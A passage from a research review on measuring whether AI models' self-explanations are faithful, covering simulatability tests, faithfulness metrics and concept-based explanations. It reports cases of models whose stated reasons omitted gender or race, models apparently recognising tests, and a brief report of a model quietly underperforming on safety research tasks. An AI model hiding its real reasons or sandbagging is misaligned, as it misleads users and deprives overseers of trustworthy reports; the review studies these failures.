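Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors, after reading it, wrongly predict the model's answer to a new input. Among the ten models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model. It was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

The name overstates what was measured. The count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation, so some of these explanations failed to help but did no harm. However, the count leaves out any explanation that misled only four predictors out of five.

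In one of the clearest cases, a car can carry straight on into a barrier or swerve into a pedestrian crossing. Carrying on kills the four people in the car: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Swerving kills two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on. Its explanation was that both options kill four people, and that a car should not steer into pedestrians who were not in its path.

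Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the stated principle had determined GPT-5.2's choice, the model would have continued straight again, but it chose to swerve. In both versions its choice killed the men and spared the women, and its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and its explanation also cited a principle against actively causing harm.

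Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000, and cited her occupation as the dominant factor. The explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education, the model predicted less than $50,000. Because race and marital status both changed, we can't tell whether one of them or the combination reversed the answer, which is a drawback of letting features change together.

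To find out which features explanations handle badly, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each one:

relative risk = rate of highly misleading explanations when the feature changes ÷ rate when it does not

A relative risk of 1 means that changing the feature does not affect the rate. The relative risk was 1.83 for whether a breast cancer patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, it was 1.4 or 1.6 for education (the paper gives both figures), about 1.3 for occupation, and close to 1 for race, sex and age. In the dilemmas, it was about 1.1 for the social status of the people involved.

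Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the difficulty of describing how the model uses complicated, relevant features, rather than from an effort to hide social bias. The averages support this, but they do not rule out bias in particular cases such as the two above. A feature's importance alone does not explain the pattern, since tumour grade influenced the breast cancer answers most but had a relative risk close to 1.

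### People as predictors

All the predictors in that study were language models, but explanations are mostly for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. It used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Each question had several follow-ups. Language models wrote some freely, while others followed set rules, such as replacing "all" with "some", substituting a related word, adding a relevant fact, or reversing something the question took for granted.

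Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by an average of 31.5 points for the weaker machine judge and 15.6 points for the stronger one. Reasoning written before the answer helped about as much. The stronger judge gained less partly because it already predicted better without explanations.

The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, gained much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg saw in explanations that are more plausible than faithful.

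The participants' notes help explain the small gain. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred from it how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. When the follow-up was almost the same question, people had usually predicted correctly already. When it altered a condition that the explanation did not address, they had to guess. Some explanations also led people to change a correct first guess. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

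On the questions that people answered, the machine predictor agreed with the human only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A large gain for machine predictors may therefore be weak evidence of how much a doctor or a judge would learn from the same explanation.

### Free-text reasons and feature importances

An explanation can also come from outside the model, as a list of the parts of the input that mattered most. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such lists with models' own explanations. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights a passage from Wikipedia and a question about it. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another, randomly drawn question about the same passage.

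A program called MExGen found the important parts by altering pieces of the passage and measuring how the model's answer changed. Each explanation listed those parts after a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the range of gains across the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
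| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Important parts, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The explanations written after the answer did worse than a mechanically chosen sentence. Fluency did not help either. The rewritten version used evidence from the same program as the templates but was far less useful than the quoted sentence.

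This ranking does not hold in every study. Explanations written after the answer were as useful as earlier reasoning in the January study, and more useful in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The follow-ups here were also unrelated questions rather than small changes to the original, so a short justification of one answer had little bearing on the next. Long reasoning covers more of the passage. In one successful case, the reasoning noted that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up asked when that office was founded. The predictor changed its prediction from a date to "no answer", which matched the model's response.

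Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama's answers. The same reasoning raised accuracy by 18.2 points on average when GPT-5 mini was predicting the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage and the task that was useful whichever model was answering.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, argue that this kind of problem can undermine the whole approach. They re-examined ConSim, a prediction test that Poché and others published in 2025. In ConSim, a language model reads a description of a classification task, example texts with a classifier's answers, and explanations of the classifier. It then predicts the classifier's answers to new texts. The tasks include identifying a person's profession from a short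 biography and judging whether a film review is favourable.

Poché and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: concepts, important words, and free-text reasons written by another language model. With three of their four predictors, concepts usually raised accuracy by only one to three points, and the other two kinds raised it less or not at all. The fourth predictor, an older Llama model, did worse with explanations.

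The researchers suspect that the predictors mostly ignored the explanations and classified the texts themselves. The best evidence comes from the film reviews, where the researchers had chosen texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. Given only the task and the names of the categories, the predictors agreed with the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time but with the classifier only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output.

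On several other datasets, predictors with no examples or explanations matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. The classifier was right on only 50 percent of these texts, so a predictor that reached 70 percent must have shared at least 40 percent of its mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Some of the same texts are apparently hard for both language models and classifiers, so a predictor can anticipate some errors without any information about the classifier.

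The quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that a person was not a dentist. Predictors scored 71.2 percent with either method. Explicitly telling predictors to imitate the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

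To prevent this, ConSim replaces the category names with labels such as "Class_0". A predictor that recognises a surgeon's biography then has to use the examples and explanations to work out which label to give. But an explanation can now help the predictor just by revealing a category's name, as Poché and colleagues show with a baseline they invented, called classes-as-concepts. The "explanation" of each category in this baseline is its real name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, which contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

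This baseline made almost no difference (0.2 points) when the category names were visible. When they were hidden, it raised accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanation, 2.2 points more than the best real explanation method. A high score on the anonymised test may therefore mean only that an explanation helps the predictor work out the hidden names. Removing those names from the explanations would not fully solve this, because a word like "scalpel" would reveal "surgeon" almost as well.

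### What subtracting a baseline fixes

NSG partly addresses the first objection. A predictor that ignores the explanation and does the task itself will make the same predictions with and without the explanation, so its gain will be zero. This shortcut makes explanations look less useful than they are. It cannot by itself produce the positive scores that Mayne and colleagues found, but it may be why some of the gains that Poché and colleagues measured were tiny.

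An explanation could still raise the score by teaching the predictor about the task, such as some cardiology. That would help only if the model under study was usually right. Averaged over the six datasets that have correct answers, the 18 models were right between 39 and 68 percent of the time. Someone who always predicted the correct answer would have been less accurate for most of the models than the predictors were without any explanation. The bank data are an exception, since many models were right more than 80 percent of the time on them.

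Shared opinions are harder to rule out than shared knowledge as the reason explanations improve predictions. The predictor and the model it predicts may make similar judgments about heart disease, right or wrong, and any sensible discussion of the patient could prompt the predictor to apply them. Explanations from other models provided most of the same improvement, though consistently less than the model's own.

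Leaked labels are a smaller problem for NSG than for ConSim. The predictor knows the original answer in both rounds, so an explanation that repeats it adds no information, and the answer options have their ordinary names. But subtraction doesn't correct for an explanation that contains the answer to the new question, as in the Office of Eastern Medicine example. The predictor sees the explanation only in the second round, so the whole benefit counts as gain. This is less likely when the new inputs are small changes to a patient's record than when they are random questions about a shared passage.

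Gains from explanations are harder to interpret when the baseline is poor. Mayne and colleagues found that, when the model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, perhaps because the prompt drew attention to a difference between the two records. Explanations cut these errors by a third to a half. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit, but any confident defence of the first answer, faithful or not, could also make predictors less inclined to expect a change.

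Hong and Roth's January study is some evidence against that reading. Their judges tended to make the opposite mistake of predicting that the model would repeat its first answer. Explanations usually reduced this tendency, especially when the first answer was wrong, so they do not always work by making that answer seem more secure. Comparing the predictors with a simple rule that always expects the same answer again would test the reading directly.

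Better predictors make the baseline more trustworthy, but they gain less from explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 points, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about 5. Even after normalisation, the gain falls from roughly 34 percent for the weaker predictors to 24 percent for the stronger ones. The explanations still helped, but the headline scores would probably have been lower if the study had used only stronger predictors.

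This also affects how far the results of Poché and colleagues apply. Their predictors had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering. Their explanations came from outside the classifier, and the new texts were not close variants of the explained ones. They do not claim that predictors never use explanations. Their clearest gains came in distinguishing similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, a hard task on which a predictor's own judgment was less reliable. They recommend using such tasks, including more of the model's errors, comparing several predictors, and adding a baseline that only leaks labels.

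Other researchers have begun to use NSG. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the predictor to anticipate the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. Judging by Poché and colleagues' results with a similar instruction, the wording alone probably won't prevent this shortcut.

Subtracting the accuracy that predictors reach without an explanation can also make an improvement look like a failure. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to follow the rules it states. After this training, predictors who had not seen the stated rule were right 78.5 percent of the time, up from 73.0 percent. The model had become easier to predict, so its explanations had less to add and NSG fell. NSG works best for comparing explanations of the same behaviour. When two models behave differently, one may score lower only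 because it is more predictable.

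## How well the measures of faithfulness work

A measure of faithfulness is useful only if it gives higher scores to more faithful explanations. This is hard to check without already knowing which explanations are more faithful, and two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example from a classifier of film reviews. Four explanation methods, including LIME, rated how much each word of a review contributed to the classifier's verdict. One measure keeps only the top-rated words and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. Another removes the top-rated words until the verdict flips, and gives better scores when this takes fewer words. LIME's explanation ranked last of the four on the first measure and best on the second.

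### Diagnosticity

To choose between measures, Chan and colleagues proposed estimating each one's diagnosticity, the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D(*F*) = P( *F* ranks *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v* )

Here *F* is the measure, and *u* and *v* are explanations of the same decision. A perfect measure scores 1, and one that ranks explanations at random scores 0.5.

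Estimating a measure's diagnosticity, or how often it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher, requires pairs in which the more faithful one is known. Chan and colleagues paired the output of methods such as LIME with random numbers assigned to the words. They proved that if each pair is in the right order with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by less than ε. But random numbers are easy to distinguish from real explanations, so a measure could rank them lower every time and still fail to tell a true explanation from a convincing false one. The method also doesn't work for explanations written in words, because random text doesn't explain anything.

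### Known answers from edited models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made harder pairs by editing what a model takes to be true:

1. Choose a question, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Edit one copy of the model to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should now answer no, for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each copy, one saying that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
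4. Score both explanations on the first copy. A good measure should give the researcher explanation the higher score.

Diagnosticity is then the share of pairs that the measure puts in the right order:

D(*F*) ≈ number of pairs with *F*(faithful) > *F*(unfaithful) ÷ number of pairs

The two explanations are equally plausible, so a measure cannot pass by rewarding plausibility. In another task, the question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two both before and after an edit that reclassifies countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture. The remaining tasks use analogies and multi-step reasoning questions.

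Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Four of the measures alter the reasoning that comes before the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, cutting it short, replacing it with dots or adding a mistake should change the answer's probability, but paraphrasing it should not. The other three are the insertion test, a prediction test and CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. Each measure has eight scores, one for each of four tasks on each model, except CC-SHAP, which has eight for each type of explanation.

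| Measure | Explanation comes | Lowest | Highest | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | after the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Prediction | after | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0 |
| CC-SHAP | after | 0.345 | 0.898 | 5 |
| CC-SHAP | before | 0.318 | 0.939 | 6 |
| Cutting short | before | 0.286 | 0.752 | 2 |
| Dots | before | 0.266 | 0.824 | 4 |
| Added mistake | before | 0.405 | 0.599 | 4 |
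| Paraphrase | before | 0.509 | 0.609 | 8 |

No measure passed convincingly. Paraphrasing did best, but only five of its eight scores were significantly better than chance, and even its highest score was modest. On multi-step questions, no measure was significantly better than chance.

The scores near zero mostly reflect the design of the comparison. The insertion test gives only a pass or a fail, and a tie counts against the measure. Most of the explanations were written in advance, so neither explanation in a pair would mention a word inserted at random, and both would pass or fail together. The prediction test has a similar problem. An observer has to predict the answer that the explanation is about, and "she is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" both lead to the prediction "no". A test that used new inputs, as NSG does, could include the question of whether Rihanna is a researcher, which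 the two edited copies should answer differently. These results are therefore weak evidence about NSG.

The known answers are uncertain because some of the edits may have failed. In the main experiments, an "edit" was just a new fact at the start of the prompt with an instruction to use it. To see whether the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation in each pair was more predictable to the model than the other. It was in nearly all of the fact checks, but in less than half of the analogies. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogies, so they may reflect failed edits.

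The results also depend on how the model was edited. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the score on the test that replaces reasoning with dots fell from 0.824 to 0.459 in the fact-checking task. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods' scores on this task, but it falls to about −0.4 without the insertion and prediction tests, which score near zero under both methods. Sun argues more generally that known answers of this kind hold only for a particular task and intervention.

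### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they change a model's input and check whether its outputs agree with each other. A faithful explainer has to be consistent in this way, but a model that produces its answers and explanations separately could be too.

CC-SHAP is their attempt to get closer to how the model uses its input. It has four steps:

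1. Estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer, by hiding different combinations of words and measuring how the answer's probability changes. This gives each word *j* a Shapley value, φ*ⱼ*.
2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values, so that *rⱼ* = φ*ⱼ* ÷ Σ|φ*ᵢ*|.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

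Suppose a diagnosis draws on a patient's age, cholesterol and chest pain in the proportions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. CC-SHAP is about 0.38 if the explanation draws on them in the proportions 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and about 0.98 if the explanation's proportions are instead 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

CC-SHAP is open to the same criticism as the earlier tests, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. It needs no specially written edits, but it still works by hiding input words and observing how the output changes. It also does not take into account what the explanation claims. "Her age was decisive" and "I disregarded her age" both draw on the patient's age, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one.

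Their objection matters most for claims about a model's internal mechanism, and less for claims that certain factors affected the answer.

### How far the measures disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. On the items about violations of common sense, 86 percent of a small Llama 2 chat model's explanations passed the insertion test, but only 19 percent passed the test that turns the stated reasons into a new input. Both tests come from Atanasova and colleagues and assess explanations written after the answer.

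A test can produce a score that has nothing to do with explanations. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacts to changes in its prompt, so on the sentence pairs it scored 0 percent on the tests where a faithful model's answer should change and 100 percent on those where the answer should stay the same.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared explanations from people, from the model itself and from other models as worked examples in prompts. They scored the model's own explanations with two measures of faithfulness. In the first, a flip test, the model edits its explanation to support a different answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model then gives that answer. The second averages three checks: a similar flip test, whether the explanation is enough to answer questions based on it, and whether the model detects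 that information is missing when key words are removed.

Across four models and six datasets, the two measures disagreed on 50.4 percent of the explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cut-off. The averaged measure scores explanations from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted one as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset. If the flip test passed 60 percent of explanations and the averaged measure passed 25 percent, they would have to disagree on at least 35 percent. But tied scores could let far more than a quarter pass the averaged measure, and at least 158 of Mistral's 250 explanations of maths problems did pass it.

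The choice of measure affected how much Mistral's accuracy on maths problems fell when its highest-scoring explanations were used as examples instead of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points with the averaged measure and by 40.5 points with the flip test. But both measures mainly test how the model responds when it reads an explanation, not whether the explanation describes an earlier decision. The examples also came from questions that the model had got wrong, and it wrote their explanations after being told the correct answer, so the answers it explained were not its own decisions.

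If measures of faithfulness all measure the same thing, training a model to score higher on one should raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using reasoning written before the answer. They trained models to score higher on each of the four tests that alter the reasoning. Scores on the other three improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. The tests seem to overlap, but not enough for one to replace another.

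### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Because the measures disagree, it is hard to tell whether larger models give more faithful explanations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran insertion tests on 75 models and found that faithfulness clearly improved with size, but other studies did not find this.

| Study | Models | What the test compares | Effect of size |
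|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 75, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights | Words mentioned and words that changed the answer | Larger models did better within each family |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | 11, with up to 40 billion | Results of several consistency tests | No clear trend |
| *Walk the Talk?* | 3 commercial models | Concepts cited and their measured effects | The oldest and weakest model scored highest |
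| Mayne and colleagues | 18, open and commercial | Predictions with and without the explanation | Improvement in Qwen, no clear trend in commercial models |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little beyond a modest level of capability. If so, a study that includes models with half a billion weights would find a stronger trend than one that compares only commercial models. The contrary evidence is also weak. Parcalabescu and Frank used 100 examples per task and could not rule out a trend, and the intervals in *Walk the Talk?* overlap heavily.

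The tasks differ as well. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense tasks, where they point out that an accurate model can probably give a reason that is both plausible and true. Some of the questions in *Walk the Talk?* were chosen because they bring those two aims into conflict. Larger models may therefore be better at reporting respectable reasons but no better at reporting embarrassing ones.

Even within one family of tests, the result can depend on how often the experimenter's edits matter. On the items about violations of common sense, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answer of Qwen's 72-billion-weight model. Let *h* be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, *f* the share of other words that they mention, and *k* the ratio of answer-changing insertions to the rest. A simplified version of the correlational test then gives:

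score = √*k* × (*h* − *f*) ÷ √( (*hk* + *f*) × ((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*) )

Take two imaginary explainers, one brief and one wordy:

| Explainer | *h* | *f* | Score if 1.4% of insertions matter | Score if half matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Wordy | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The brief explainer scores nearly twice as high as the other when few insertions matter and slightly lower when half of them do, although neither explainer has changed. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations of five different lengths and plotted *h* against *f*. The area under the curve ranges from 0.5 to 1 and does not depend on *k*. Larger models also did better on this measure, so wordiness alone does not explain the trend in the data.

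Large models still fail individual tests. Siegel and colleagues gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text did not settle this. When they inserted "greyish" before "building", the model gave a 93.8 percent probability that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention the colour.

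### Average performance and worst cases

Diagnosticity, correlations and NSG are all averages, and an average can be good even when explanations fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a hospital's model gives faithful explanations for 90 percent of patients. Now suppose that for one patient in a hundred it relies on race, which it has learned in training not to mention, and its explanation is false every time. The overall rate falls only to 89.1 percent, a change that would be hard to detect in a random sample of patients.

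Testing more patients of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not solve this problem. Siegel and colleagues warn that if models mainly conceal the reasons people would disapprove of, tests on ordinary tasks will systematically overestimate faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness on ordinary questions relates to faithfulness when a model may be trying to obscure its reasoning. They also saw occasional signs that models recognised they were being tested, so behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

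In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

Testing claims about worst-case faithfulness requires searching for failures instead of sampling typical inputs. Siegel and colleagues suggest tasks on which a model can reach full accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore. To explain its answers truthfully, the model would have to admit breaking the instruction. A false explanation would be strong evidence of concealment, but a model that passed might still misreport its reasoning under some other, untested incentive.

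## Explanations built from concepts and simplified models

Written explanations seldom state how much each factor mattered, so in most tests researchers have to infer it from the wording. For a concept explanation, researchers look for concepts in a network's activations and give a number for how much each one contributed to the output. Anyone can then add up the contributions and compare the total with the network's actual output.

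### Finding concepts in a network

Take a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. A blue-whitish veil or irregular streaks suggest cancer, while a typical pigment network, a regular mesh of brown lines, suggests a harmless mole. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, find such concepts in four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that do not. They used 50 pairs for each concept.
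2. Run the images through the network and record the activations near its end.
3. Fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept direction.
4. For a new image, measure how far its activations extend along that direction. This is the image's score for the concept.

The explanation also needs an importance for each concept, which is its weight in favour of a given answer. With invented numbers, the explanation of one image might look like this:

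| Concept | Score | Importance for "malignant" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Typical pigment network | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 1.5 in favour of "malignant".

Other methods need no labelled examples. They cluster similar activations or split them into recurring components, and a person then names each cluster or component by looking at the matching parts of images. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool of this kind, is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few components at a time.

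### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turned this sum into a test called SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness. The surrogate here is the calculation that leads from the explanation back to the network's outputs:

rebuilt output for an answer = the sum, over its concepts, of score × importance

Suppose the same calculation gives 1.5 for "malignant" and 0.5 for "benign", while the network's real outputs are 2.0 and 0. Each rebuilt output is off by 0.5. When the outputs are converted to probabilities, the network gives "malignant" 0.88 and the surrogate gives it 0.73, an error of 0.15. SURF reports both kinds of error, averaged over many images. A test that checked only the top answer would find no error here, because both the network and the surrogate rank "malignant" first.

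Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a fair test. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the mental calculation a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances. The test should compare the outputs for all possible answers, not just the chosen one.

Two earlier tests, introduced with the explanation methods ICE and ConceptSHAP, meet none of these requirements. ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them into the network's own final step. ConceptSHAP's test trains an extra network to rebuild them. No reader could do either calculation mentally, and neither test uses the concepts' importance scores.

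Kumar and Ahuja compared the tests on explanations whose quality they already knew. They first took the weights in an image classifier's final step as its concepts and importances, which makes a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concepts as well. The table shows the error in probabilities, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
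|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's test gave its best score to the entirely random explanation, and ICE's test did not detect the random importances. SURF ranked all three explanations correctly. But it was bound to give the perfect explanation a score of zero, because that explanation has the same form as SURF's own sum. Random numbers are also as weak a baseline here as in Chan and colleagues' comparison.

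Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, allowing each of them five concepts per answer. These are the results for a classifier of everyday objects:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top answer as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
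| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

On a second task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the ages implied by the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average. The network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. They suggest this is partly because most of the methods find the concepts for an answer using only images that get that answer. Concepts found in photographs of pianos, for example, may produce meaningless scores for a photograph of a crab. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts rose, and both soon levelled off.

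The verdict is a little harsh on some methods. CRAFT, for example, measures a concept's importance by how sensitive the output is to it. This might rank the concepts correctly without giving the right number to multiply by. Kumar and Ahuja calculated importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the network's weights, which suits the test better. But if multiplying is the wrong calculation, readers of a CRAFT explanation still need to know the right one.

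*FACE* (2025) instead removes the most important concepts from the activations step by step and counts a steep fall in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero may leave traces of it, disturb other concepts, or produce activations unlike those of any real image, for which a network's behaviour is unpredictable. The same objection applies to the erasure test in NeuroFaith, though FACE and NeuroFaith at least intervene on the network, whereas SURF only compares outputs.

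SURF also covers only the network's final step, where the output really is a weighted sum. A good score would mean that the explanation combines the concepts much as the network does, but wouldn't show how the network identified the veil from the pixels.

### Sending the decision through named concepts

Researchers can replace a network's final step instead of describing it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks trained from the start to predict concepts and to base their answers only on those predictions. This requires concept labels for the training data, which few datasets have. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by starting from a trained network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave the network unchanged up to its last step, calculate the concept scores, and train a new last step that uses only those scores. The new step is a weighted sum, and training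 pushes as many weights as possible to zero.

These weights are the new model's decision rule, so a hospital that switches to that model gets an accurate account of how concept scores become a diagnosis. If the hospital keeps the original network and uses the new model to explain it, the new model is only a surrogate, and the explanation is as post-hoc as any other.

Switching usually costs some accuracy:

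| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| 100 kinds of object | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 200 bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the last two give the probability that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. On the first set of lesions, eight concepts performed nearly as well as the whole network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the performance comparable everywhere except on the 100 kinds of object, which is generous given the drops in the first and last rows.

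The residual in the last column is an extra predictor that takes the full activations as input and corrects the concept-based answer. It restores most of the accuracy by using information that bypasses the concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as reducing faithfulness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual intervenes only when the concept-based prediction is wrong, but in those cases the concepts do not account for the answer.

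In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) went back to building concepts into the network, so that each concept's contribution to the output can be traced exactly. They report competitive accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. As with any built-in design, this explains the new network, not one already in use.

### Random concepts and noisy labels

A concept bottleneck model's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts mean anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the named concepts with random directions. With enough random directions, the models came close to the original network's accuracy and did nearly as well as models with the same number of real concepts. This can happen because random directions can preserve the information in the activations. For example, if the activations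 vary in only 50 independent ways, 50 random directions are enough to recover them, and the last step can then do whatever the original network did.

Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concept scores directly. They call a bottleneck faithful if its scores match the concepts present in the images it will classify. This is narrower than faithfulness to the original network, which might detect irregular streaks without using them.

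Developers rarely have true concept labels for their own images. They often get labels from a model that links images and text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and these labels contain mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that the bottleneck can still be faithful if, for every concept and every activation,

average of (supplied label − true label) × activation = 0

The condition requires that labelling errors not rise or fall with anything the network detects. Training adjusts the weights until the average of (score − supplied label) × activation reaches zero. With true labels, it would stop when the average of (score − true label) × activation reached zero. These averages differ by the average of labelling error × activation, so if that is zero, training stops in the same place either way. The proof assumes that a single linear layer produces the scores, that the training objective is standard,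 and that training reaches the best solution.

If the labelling model rates irregular streaks too high in some lesions and too low in others at random, the errors cancel out. But if it mistakes hairs for streaks, its errors occur in images with hair. If the network detects hair, the new layer will then use hair as evidence of streaks and give a hairy mole a high streak score.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. The third column below shows the accuracy with a trained last step. The fourth shows the accuracy with the correct rule for turning concepts into answers, so that "red", "striped" and "square" always give "red striped square".

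| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained last step | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but for very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
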